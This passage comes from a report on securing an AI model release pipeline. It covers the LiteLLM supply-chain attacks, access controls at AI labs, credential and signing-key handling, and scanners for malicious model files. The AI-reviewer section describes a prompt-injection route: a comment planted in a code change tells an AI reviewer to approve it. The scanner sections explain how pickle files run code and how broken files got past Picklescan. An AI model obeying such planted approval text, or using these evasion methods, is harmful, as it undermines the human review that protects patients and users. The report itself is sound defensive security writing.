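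| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the container images |

The release still needed two people, one to start it and one to approve it. Earlier that week, however, LiteLLM had relaxed its rule so that it could publish more often, and any two engineers could now release without the device in the office. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. As far as LiteLLM could tell, neither engineer knowingly approved anything. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, in which its head of security mentioned three engineers' accounts but did not yet know how the attacker had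 obtained the tokens. The company's later description of the attack establishes that the three accounts belonged to the owner and the two maintainers.

The malware stayed on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even in programs that never used LiteLLM, and collected passwords and keys. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. When Martin wrote on 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. If Ben's testing software had installed this version, the attacker might have gained his approval credentials, leaving the triage-7 company with the same problem as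 LiteLLM.

If the approval rule had not been relaxed, its office-device requirement would have stopped the attacker from approving the release with a stolen token. But Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed that requirement too. The attacker probably used the engineers' tokens because switching off more rules would have left more traces in the logs.

Cancelling the master key in May would have prevented this attack. Giving the agents a token that could only propose changes would very probably have prevented it too, because the attacker would have had no easy way to take the engineers' tokens or switch off the rules. The best defence against the theft of an owner's token is to have a system outside the owner's control enforce a rule that no single account can change the release rules. For triage-7, this would mean keeping the deployment service's list of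 required approvals in the production account, where an administrator of the code repository has no permissions.

An alarm would also have helped. The attacker began overriding the protections 91 minutes before the malware appeared. An alert to every engineer's phone when someone turned off branch protection might have given them time to stop the release.

### What frontier developers say they do

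Companies that train the most capable models publish some of their access rules, which focus on preventing theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. Its examples of access controls for unreleased weights include multi-party approval, multi-factor login and detailed logging. Only authorized staff can use interfaces to the weights, and OpenAI regularly reviews their access. The company also screens employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. OpenAI calls this list of controls non-exhaustive, and it does not specify who may change a model or its settings in production.

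Anthropic has been more specific about production access, though mainly in an older document. *Frontier Model Security* describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to production-critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. Anthropic recommended this pattern to other AI developers. In a 2025 report on its stronger security measures, it listed two-party authorization and change management among the controls protecting its own weights.

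However, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's policy at that time as putting "sophisticated" insiders out of scope. These included anyone who had access to systems that process weights, or who could request it for a limited time. At the triage-7 company, anyone who could ask a coworker for access to the weights would therefore be out of scope. Anthropic has since replaced the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that security must cover insider threats under the new version, and that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

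Anthropic's safety roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, includes goals that go further than approvals. The company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". It has also built prototypes of isolated research environments and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. These are targets, not finished controls, and Anthropic omits some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

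Outsiders can rarely check whether such controls work, but failures sometimes become public. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026. The company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. The harm was limited because the contractors could use the models but not change them, and nobody took any weights. Even a company that guards its weights carefully can overlook an account at a supplier.

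### AI as author and reviewer

A person who tells an AI agent what to write and corrects its mistakes is an author of the resulting change, so someone else still needs to approve it. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure does not measure how often a second person approved these changes.

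Under SLSA's source track, an AI reviewer cannot be the second party, because SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human. Oddly, this definition also makes the number of required reviewers depend on whether an agent or a person uploads the change. If an agent uploads a new chat template from its own account, two trusted people must review it. If Ana uploads the same template from her account, only Ben has to. If Ana uploads the agent's work without reading it, Ben is the only human who has looked at it, although two people are on record. The triage-7 company could close this gap by making agents use their own accounts, never Ana's.

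SLSA lets an organization exempt a "trusted robot" from review, such as a program that copies code between repositories, provided no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An AI reviewer running from a locked configuration might meet this condition and still be open to manipulation in a way that a copying program is not, because it reads the change it is judging. An attacker can write a comment in that change telling the reviewer to approve, without touching the reviewer's own code.

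AI reviewers also tend to share causes of failure with AI authors. If one copy of a model writes the template and another reviews it, both may overlook the same fault, and an attacker who can mislead one copy can probably mislead the other. This shared cause could easily be the largest number in the sum above. Using a different company's model should reduce the overlap but may not eliminate it.

A serious argument against requiring human approval is that agents can produce changes faster than people can read them. A tired engineer who approves a hundred changes a day may be a worse reviewer than a program that reads every line. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If they do, a required human signature could become a formality.

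An AI reviewer should probably be able to block a change but not approve one. It can then catch what Ben misses, and an attacker who deceives it still has to get past Ben. The company should count it as a full second party only if Ana cannot change its instructions, choose its model or access its approval credential, and only after testing it with planted faults, including text written to manipulate it. Even then, a human should approve anything that goes to patients. The company can keep that workload manageable by requiring human review only for the release bundle and the rules that protect it.

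### Small teams and fast research

These controls take time, and the complaint that they take too much should be taken seriously. OpenAI says its stronger security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August a significant number of its research workloads were still on hold while staff moved them to safer environments. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and much of its work since then has gone into measuring how much they would reduce productivity. Both companies have large security teams. A start-up has fewer people to share the work, so triage-7 may have to wait if Ben is ill.

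Rushed teams also loosen rules, as LiteLLM did that week in October. If everyone resents a control, the team may suspend it at the first urgent deadline, so a modest rule that people keep following can be more useful than a strict one.

Most of the burden at the large developers, however, comes from securing research. The triage-7 company can let Ana run experiments freely on her own machines, as long as nothing from those machines reaches production without going through the build service and Ben's review. If the company releases one version a month and a review takes Ben a day, the delay is short compared with the time spent on training and testing. Urgent repairs need a faster route, such as a recorded emergency override.

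Small teams can use two-party approval, since it needs only two people. Anthropic said in its older statement that even new AI labs without a large enterprise's resources can put these controls in place. It is harder for a developer working alone, who can reach Level 3 of SLSA's source track but not Level 4. They could ask a customer or a trusted outsider to approve releases. If that isn't possible, they should tell the hospital plainly that one stolen account could change the model its patients use.

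## Managing credentials and signing keys

The permissions that keep Ana, Ben and Chloe apart exist mostly as *secrets* stored in files and settings pages. A secret is a string of characters, such as a password, token or key, that grants access to whoever holds it. A thief with enough secrets can therefore recombine the access that the company deliberately split.

A pipeline like triage-7's would hold at least these:

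| Secret | Normal use | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Renting machines, reading storage | Copy or delete weights and training data; run up a large bill for graphics processors |
| Model-hub token | Downloading and uploading models | Read private models; with write access, replace files that others load |
| Code-hosting token | Changing code and its review rules | Edit the chat template or switch off review |
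| Package-publishing token | Releasing the Python package that hospitals use to reach triage-7 | Send malware to everyone who installs the next version |
| Database password | Reading and writing stored records | Read patients' messages, or mark an unreviewed version as approved |
| Signing key | Vouching for digests | Make a malicious file pass every signature check |

The damage from a leaked secret depends on what the secret permits. *Exposure Report*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 of an AI company's private models. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left a key on GitHub for two months. Anyone who found it could have queried private models that xAI appeared to have made for work with internal data from Musk's companies.

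### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Seven months before the October attack on its release process, LiteLLM lost a publishing token through Trivy, an Aqua Security program that scans code and containers for known vulnerabilities. A scanner needs broad read access to whatever it examines, including settings and memory that contain secrets, so, as Trend Micro points out, an attacker who takes over a scanner gets legitimate access to those secrets.

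In late February an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's pipeline and stole the access token of an automated account. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. By 24 March the compromise had spread to LiteLLM.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the chief executive and chief technology officer of the company behind LiteLLM, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that every step of LiteLLM's pipeline ran in one shared environment. The credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries were stored there permanently as environment variables, which are named values that any program in the environment can read. The pipeline also fetched the security scanner Trivy without fixing a version, so a compromised copy ran and could read everything in the environment.

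The attackers then uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 soon after. They did not need to deceive LiteLLM's reviewers or change its code on GitHub, which stayed clean. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that they got an API token through Trivy, although LiteLLM at first suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys. Willison (2026) lists the files it looked for, including `.vault-token`, which can hold a login to a store of other secrets. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed either version to treat every credential on that machine as exposed. The attackers used stolen publishing tokens to poison more packages, and three days later the same campaign reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

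LiteLLM says the two versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, since PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down into 79 minutes until the first report and another 72 until it acted. It also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies.

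Afterwards, LiteLLM replaced its keys and began splitting the pipeline into four isolated environments: one for each of two kinds of test, one for security scans and one for publishing. That separation alone would have prevented Trivy from accessing the PyPI token. The company also began replacing its stored publishing credentials with ones that expire.

### How a job gets a short-lived credential

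Under the older method, Ana creates a token on the registry's website and pastes it into the pipeline's settings, where it works until someone cancels it. With short-lived credentials, the pipeline stores no token. Each job gets a credential when it needs one through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm the identity of a person or program to another.

Suppose triage-7's build service runs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running pipelines, and the registry is in a cloud account. The exchange goes like this:

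1. The upload job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub fills in facts about the job, known as claims, including its repository, its branch and its workflow (the script that defines the job). GitHub then signs the token.
2. The job sends the identity token to the cloud account.
3. The cloud account checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with a rule that an administrator wrote earlier. The rule might accept only the workflow `release.yml` on the main branch of the triage repository.
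4. If everything matches, the cloud account returns an access token that allows one action, adding a new version to the registry, for a few minutes.
5. The job uploads the files, and the token expires without anyone having to cancel it.

The sample identity token in GitHub's *About security hardening with OpenID Connect* expires five minutes after it is issued. GitHub itself sets the token's claims, so a developer cannot start a job from an experimental branch and pass it off as a release. GitHub also added claims that identify the exact version of the workflow file, which lets an administrator write a narrower rule (GitHub, 2023).

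PyPI calls this exchange *trusted publishing* when a project uses it to upload packages. PyPI's access token lasts 15 minutes. In the example in PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*, the rule specifies a repository, a workflow and an environment (a GitHub label that can have its own protections), but no branch. A project that wants to release only from its main branch can set that limit in the environment, and GitHub recommends adding such rules.

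PyPI also checks the permanent ID number of the GitHub repository's owner. Without that check, a stranger could register a username the owner had given up and gain the right to publish. PyPI has no equivalent check for GitLab, so projects there have to keep control of their old names.

PyPI exchanges GitHub's identity token for one of its own, though it could have accepted GitHub's directly. One reason is that PyPI's tokens all begin with `pypi-`, so GitHub's scanners can spot a leaked one in public code and PyPI can then cancel it automatically.

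Model training can outlast these time limits. A token requested at the start of a thirty-hour run will expire long before there are weights to upload, so a separate job should upload them and request its own token when training ends. Triage-7's weights come to 10 GB, and uploading them within 15 minutes requires about 90 megabits per second. A much larger model would need a longer limit or a new token for each part of the upload.

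Not every pipeline can switch to trusted publishing immediately. LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, which was not on PyPI's April list of supported services. CircleCI's *Publish to PyPI using OIDC trusted publishing* still described the feature as a preview in August. LiteLLM began moving its publishing to GitHub Actions instead.

### A year compared with 15 minutes

A token valid for a year lasts about 35,000 times as long as one valid for 15 minutes. If the triage-7 company uploads one release a month and issues a new 15-minute token each time, a valid token exists for 180 minutes a year, or 0.03% of the time. A thief who copies the pipeline's settings at a random moment would almost certainly find no usable token. If the company used a year-long token instead, the thief would have six months of access on average.

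A short-lived token offers almost no extra protection if an attacker is inside the upload job while it runs. Every run has a token, and 15 minutes is long enough to publish malware.

In May 2026, an attacker published malware under the genuine identity of TanStack, a set of libraries for building websites. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attacker did this without stealing a stored token or changing the publishing workflow. A misconfigured workflow let an outsider's code run, and that code poisoned a cache of files shared with the project's own jobs. Malicious code then read the OIDC token from a running job's memory and used it to publish. LiteLLM reports that the wider campaign hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main public site for JavaScript packages, and two on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of the Python library from the AI company Mistral.

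PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that a weak workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential. It recommends doing all building in a job that cannot request a token, and publishing from a separate job that only fetches and uploads the finished files. It also suggests requiring a person to approve each use of the publishing environment, because by default anyone who can commit freely to the repository can change when the workflow runs. Permission to publish belongs to the project, so removing a former employee's account does not remove a publishing rule they set up.

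Some limits on changing releases help regardless of the type of token an attacker holds. In July, as Willison noted, PyPI began refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, so an attacker can no longer add a malicious file to an old version that people trust. Triage-7's registry goes further and stops the build service from changing any existing version.

### Vaults and scanning

Some services accept only a fixed password or key. A *secret vault* is a program that encrypts and stores these secrets, releases each one only to approved people and programs, and logs every request. The jobs can open the vault with identity tokens, so the company does not have to store a password for it.

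Storing secrets in one place also makes that place a target. In June 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorized access to the secrets of Spaces, the applications it hosts for users, and advised affected users to replace their secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that the disclosure does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

A secret can also leak after it leaves the vault. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied hosted AI applications on three platforms. They flagged 936 whose developers had stored secrets as officially advised but whose code might print them to public logs. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. Many of the rest were harmless, such as code that printed only the first five characters of a key. If the sample is typical, about 175 of the 936 were leaking secrets.

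The AI profile by Booth and colleagues recommends continuous monitoring of each environment for plaintext secrets, under task PO.5.1. Scanners look for known patterns, such as the `pypi-` prefix, and some then test whether the key still works. Keys can be in many places besides the current code, including old versions of files, container images, logs and Ana's notebooks, which mix code with its printed results. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that about 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack.

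Scanners miss some credentials. Gu and colleagues found 2,934 different tokens in the source code of applications on Hugging Face, even though the site runs a scanner. After March, nobody should run a scanner in the same job as the release credentials. The triage-7 company can give the scanner a copy of the files in a separate job that has no publishing rights or other access to the registry.

### How often secrets leak

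Several recent studies have counted leaked secrets in very different samples. Besides those by Wiz, GitGuardian, and Gu and colleagues, *Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched popular websites as they ran, and The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes GitGuardian's scan of company servers accidentally exposed to the internet.

| Study | Where it looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
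| Wiz | GitHub material linked to companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, 2025 | 65% of the companies had at least one verified leak |
| GitGuardian | About 1.94 billion public GitHub commits (saved changes), 2025 | 28.65 million new secrets, including 1.28 million for AI services |
| Gu and colleagues | Code and containers of 972,546 applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, 2024–2025 | 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications (0.5%) |
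| The Hacker News | Exposed GitLab servers and container registries, 2025 | 80,000 credentials, of which 10,000 still worked; 18% of container images held secrets |
| *Keys on Doormats* | 10 million websites | 1,748 working keys to 14 services |

Wiz's 65% is a share of companies, not of secrets, so a company that leaked a single minor key counts as much as one that exposed a thousand models. Wiz also searched much more thoroughly than usual, going through old commits, deleted copies of repositories, workflow logs and employees' personal accounts. One company with a leak had no public repositories. At LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, Wiz found keys in notebooks as well as ordinary code, and some gave management rights over the company's account.

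The reported share of secrets that still work varies widely, mainly because the studies start from different groups of secrets. Of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked when it retested them in January 2026. It also found 24,008 unique secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, but only 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. The 8.8% is a share of everything that looked like a secret, including keys that may never have worked, so the 64% is more useful for estimating how long a real key stays dangerous after it leaks.

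GitGuardian and Wiz both sell protection against leaks, and the headline growth figures need careful reading. GitGuardian reports that new secrets rose 34% in 2025, but its previously published count for 2024, 23.77 million, would make the rise 21%. By either figure, secrets grew more slowly than commits, which rose 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell.

GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the tool, because its users may be less experienced or more likely to be connecting new services. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since developers decide what to accept.

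### Cancelling and replacing secrets

*Revocation* cancels a secret, and *rotation* replaces it with a new one. Deleting the file that contained the secret does neither. Wiz found the token to those 1,000 private models in a deleted copy of a repository.

Companies often know about a leak and leave the key working. GitGuardian attributes this to fear of outages, because cancelling a key may stop something important if nobody is sure which programs use it. Some companies never hear about the leak. Almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply. Warnings help when they arrive. About half of the keys in *Keys on Doormats* were gone within two weeks of the researchers' disclosures.

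For a routine rotation, Chloe can create a second database password, move the servers to it, check that nothing still uses the old one, and then cancel the old one. After a leak, she should cancel the old password first, although this could interrupt a service that sorts urgent messages. Practising routine rotations every few months makes emergency ones faster, because Chloe will already know which programs need the new password. The last step in both cases is to try the old credential and confirm that it fails. If LiteLLM had done this in May, it would have found that the master key behind October's attack still worked.

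### Protecting the keys that sign

The OIDC exchange also depends on a secret, the private key that GitHub uses to sign identity tokens. Anyone who stole such a key could forge tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case cited by NIST in which foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to enter government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

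*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) set out draft guidance on this problem for comment, and NIST and CISA finalised the guidance as IR 8587 in September 2026. It concentrates on protecting the keys that sign tokens, limiting what each key can do, and verifying every token properly before granting access. It also covers token lifetimes, revocation, logging and the reuse of stolen tokens. Cloud providers are responsible for guarding their signing keys and issuing tokens securely, and customers for configuring the service, managing access rules and reviewing permissions. In triage-7's case, GitHub has to protect its key, but a rule that accepts any branch would be the company's mistake.

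NIST and CISA wrote the guidance for federal agencies and their cloud providers, though Galluzzo says that anyone who manages access with tokens can use it. It mainly covers tokens signed with a private key and checked with a public one, including the identity token in the exchange. Plain API keys, such as one pasted into a settings page, are largely outside its scope, though they make up much of what leaks.

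The company's own release-signing key needs similar protection. If it is a file on Ben's laptop, anyone who copies the file can sign releases indefinitely without leaving a trace. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates a key and never exports it. A program sends the device a digest and receives a signature, so an intruder can misuse the key only while they have access to the device, and the device logs each use.

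The device will sign any digest that an authorized program sends, so the list of authorized programs matters as much as the hardware. For triage-7, the list should contain only a small signing program that checks that Ben approved the exact digest before sending it to the device. If the build service could use the key directly, malicious code in a training run could sign its own output. Changing the list should require two people.

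Chloe's servers also need a trustworthy copy of the public key. Since March, LiteLLM has signed its container images with a single key and published the public key in its GitHub repository. It recommends fetching the public key by commit hash, which nobody can alter. Fetching it by release tag is easier, but an attacker who could turn off the repository's protection rules could move the tag to a commit containing their own public key, then sign malware with the matching private key.

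If someone steals the release key, the company has to make a new one, give the new public key to every server, and remove the old public key. This also invalidates the old signatures on genuine releases, including triage-6, which Chloe may need for a rollback. The company therefore has to re-sign every release it still wants to use. It cannot rely on the dates in the old signatures to pick out the genuine ones, because a thief can write any date, unless an independent service recorded the time. (Identity-based signing, which uses a job's identity instead of a long-lived key, avoids much of this work.)

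Re-signing takes seconds, since a year of monthly releases with seven artifacts each, counting the container, is only 84 digests. Checking that each file is genuine before re-signing it takes longer. After the March attack, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases by comparing the published packages with the source code. The triage-7 company can do the same for its template and settings, but not for its weights, because retraining would produce different numbers. To check the weights, it needs digests that it recorded before the theft and kept where the thief could not change them. If it has no such record for triage-6, Chloe should not roll back to it.

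## Scanning model files before they are used

A digest can show that a file has not changed since someone approved it, but not whether the file was safe to begin with. Ana built triage-7 on a model she downloaded from strangers. If that download had contained malware, the company could have signed and stored it correctly, and every later integrity check would have passed. The company has to examine outside files before anyone there opens them, because opening a file in many model formats is enough to start an attack.

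### Why opening a model file can run code

*Pickle* is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, relies on it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe how a loader works through the list:

1. At one instruction, the loader imports a function that the file names. It can come from any Python library on the machine.
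2. At the next few instructions, the loader collects the values to give that function.
3. At another, it calls the function with those values and keeps the result.
4. It carries on to the end of the list and returns the finished object.

Legitimate libraries need this freedom because rebuilding a complicated object may require a special function. But an attacker can instead name a function that runs commands. The commands run at step 3, before the program has a model to inspect, with all the access of the person who opened the file. On Ana's laptop, they could copy her registry token. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction in the format, six of which can lead to code running.

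Programmers have known since at least 2011 that loading a pickle file can run malicious code, but the format remains popular. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle model, and 21% had only pickle models, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

A model's configuration file can name Python files in the same repository to build the model. If the user has allowed custom code, the loader runs those files before it reads any weights, so malicious code can run even if the weights are harmless or missing.

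A chat template is a small program too, as Fogel and colleagues showed with altered templates. Most software runs templates in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can only process text. Without a sandbox, a template may be able to reach the server's operating system. Even a sandboxed template can add text that leads a person, or an AI agent with access to a command line, to take a harmful action.

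Other formats carry similar risks. Keras, another model-building library, describes a model's structure in JSON, a plain text format. The description looks like data, but the loader turns it into working code. Google's security team has said that "models are code", as quoted by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

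The simplest scanners read a pickle file without running it and look for functions on a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, works this way. It is quick, but nobody can list every function in every Python library that an attacker might misuse. A denylist also raises false alarms, because many functions are harmless with some values and dangerous with others. Kellas and colleagues describe a model for finding names in English text, with over a million downloads, in which Hugging Face's scanner marks some functions as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, they had to review its operations by hand and then read the source code of the library that made it.

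A scanner also has to read a file the way a loader does. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. Each contained code that would connect to an outside address and give an attacker control of the machine. Both files were broken partway through. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it searched for forbidden functions, so it reported an error and missed the malicious code. A loader runs each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code ran before the loader reached the fault. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the company's report and changed the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the method than an attack on a particular target.

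That flaw is fixed, but researchers keep finding others. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that passed two leading scanners. A company should reject any file that its scanner cannot finish reading, and treat a clean result as only weak evidence that the file is safe.

An allowlist instead permits only listed functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes the one the security firm built for its tool Fickling. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything else or start another round of loading. The firm inspected 3,000 pickle files from Hugging Face's most popular repositories and found that most used the same few functions, so the list could be short. In the firm's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The firm had made the malicious files by inserting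 known kinds of attack into clean files, so the test is weak evidence of how Fickling would perform against an attacker who has studied the list.

Ohayon and colleagues tried to do without lists. Their scanner, SafePickle, calculates what share of a file's instructions belongs to each kind:

share of kind *i* = (number of instructions of kind *i*) ÷ (total number of instructions)

A classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts whether the mixture is malicious. It takes about a millisecond per file and doesn't need updating when a library adds a function. But because it relies on a file's overall pattern, it can flag a file that is unusual but harmless.

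### Restricted loaders and safer formats

People can ignore a scanner's warning about a file and load it anyway. A restricted loader checks the file against a list of allowed functions while opening it, and stops if the file uses a function that isn't on the list. PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default since version 2.6.

Some harmless models no longer load under PyTorch's restricted loader. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model the loader would block. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some library developers have responded by turning off the restriction in their own software, so users may lose the protection without choosing to.

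PickleBall is designed to reduce this problem by making a separate list for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions a legitimate model made with that library could need, and permits only those. Kellas and colleagues tested it on 252 legitimate and 84 malicious models. It blocked all the malicious models, loaded 79.8% of the legitimate ones, and added about 2.6% to the loading time. An attacker could still try to misuse the permitted functions, but this is much harder than when any function can be called.

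The most dependable option is a file format with no instructions for calling functions. SafeTensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights, and independent auditors have reviewed it. If the base model for triage-7 is available in SafeTensors, Ana should use that version and not open the pickle copy that many repositories also keep for older software.

SafeTensors files contain only a model's weights, so the code that defines its structure has to come from somewhere else. For common types of model, that is a well-known library the company already uses, but an unusual model may need custom code from the unknown publisher of the weights. A repository can therefore contain safe weight files and a malicious configuration file.

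Some formats are advertised as safe to load while still storing a complete model. Digregorio and colleagues tested two of them, Keras with its "safe mode" on and Skops, which is for a different family of models. They found six flaws, each of which would have let a malicious file run any code when someone loaded it. In one case, the loader accepted the safe-mode option but ignored it without warning for an older file type. The developers have fixed all six flaws.

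Digregorio and colleagues then uploaded eleven test files, seven malicious and four harmless, to Hugging Face, with permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled four of the malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", while one got no final label because a scanner never finished. The two files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the site's scanners supported, so they got that label without a proper scan. The site also marked two of the harmless files as unsafe.

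These labels matter because people trust them. In a survey of 53 practitioners by the same team, 44 worried about malicious code when they saw a loading script with Keras's safe mode off, but only eight did when it was on. About three-quarters said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans its files. The sample was small and was recruited partly through social media, but the drop from 44 to eight is large.

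### Running the file and watching it

A company can also open the file on an isolated machine and record the actions this triggers. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, point out that this works better for models than for ordinary programs because harmless models behave alike. Loading a model from disk involves reading its file and reserving memory, but it should not involve contacting a remote server or reading the user's passwords.

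RE-MOAT records every request that the program loading a model makes to the operating system and compares it with a list of expected actions. Its developers built the list by running 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. Supporting another model-building library would take an experienced analyst one to two days. When they loaded 77,974 real model files, the tool flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious.

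ModelShield, which Ali and Case (2026) present in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, also runs the model on invented input, because some attacks start only when someone uses the model. It traces each action back to the operation that caused it and compares the sequence of actions with 195 attack patterns. Scanning takes 12.3 seconds or less for half of all models. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

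They also ran four ordinary scanners on the same 41 models. ModelScan caught 29% of them, Picklescan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The comparison is biased in ModelShield's favor because the sample contains only models that it had found, and nobody knows how many it missed.

Watching what a file does can miss malicious code that stays inactive until a certain date or until it recognises a particular company's network. A clean result shows only that nothing happened during that observation. RE-MOAT has no defence against code that tries to detect it, though in June its developers knew of no model in circulation that did so.

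### How the tools compare

Most of these tools have now been through at least one test on PickleBall's collection of models, or a lightly corrected version of it:

| Tool | Test by | Files in the test | Malicious files caught | Legitimate files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | Trail of Bits | Clean public files, and copies with attacks inserted | 100% | 1% |
| Fickling | Digregorio and colleagues | 80 malicious, 254 legitimate | 100% | 37.8% |
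| PyTorch's restricted loader | Digregorio and colleagues | Same 334 files | 100% | 37.8% |
| ModelScan | Digregorio and colleagues | Same 334 files | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| RE-MOAT | Digregorio and colleagues | Same 334 files | 73.8% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 84 malicious, 252 legitimate | 100% | 20.2% |
| SafePickle | Ohayon and colleagues | Part of their own 727 files | 87.5% | 3.1% |
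| SafePickle | Ohayon and colleagues | 82 malicious, 255 legitimate, from PickleBall's collection | 93.0% | 39.2% |

Fickling's false-alarm rate is 1% in Trail of Bits' test and 37.8% in PickleBall's. Trail of Bits built its list of allowed functions from popular Hugging Face files and tested it on files from the same site, so most of them used functions already on the list. PickleBall's collection includes models from specialised libraries, which need functions of their own. A company that uses only mainstream language models should expect a rate nearer 1%, while one that uses specialised audio or imaging models should expect a rate nearer 37.8%.

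SafePickle's false-alarm rate rises in the same way, from 3.1% on its makers' own files to 39.2% on files another team had collected. Ohayon and colleagues still rank it above PickleBall, 81% to 76%, by F1, a score that combines missed files with false alarms. That ranking looks wrong, because the usual F1 formula gives about 59% when applied to SafePickle's rates on the 82 malicious and 255 legitimate files. The same formula reproduces PickleBall's 76%.

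A scanner's test results can depend as much on how the tester counts flagged files as on the scanner itself. Ohayon and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged every legitimate file in PickleBall's collection, whereas Digregorio and colleagues found that it flagged 16 of 254. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as flagged if ModelScan listed any issue, which may explain some of the gap.

RE-MOAT's 73.8% depends on what counts as malicious. It missed 21 files, 18 of which ran code that only printed a message or did something equally trivial. Digregorio and colleagues argue that such files do no harm, and by their definition the tool made no mistakes. For a company deciding whether to admit a file, the stricter definition, which counts these files as malicious, is better. Loading a language model shouldn't involve running somebody's test code, and Ben should refuse any model that runs it,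 even if the code only prints "hello".

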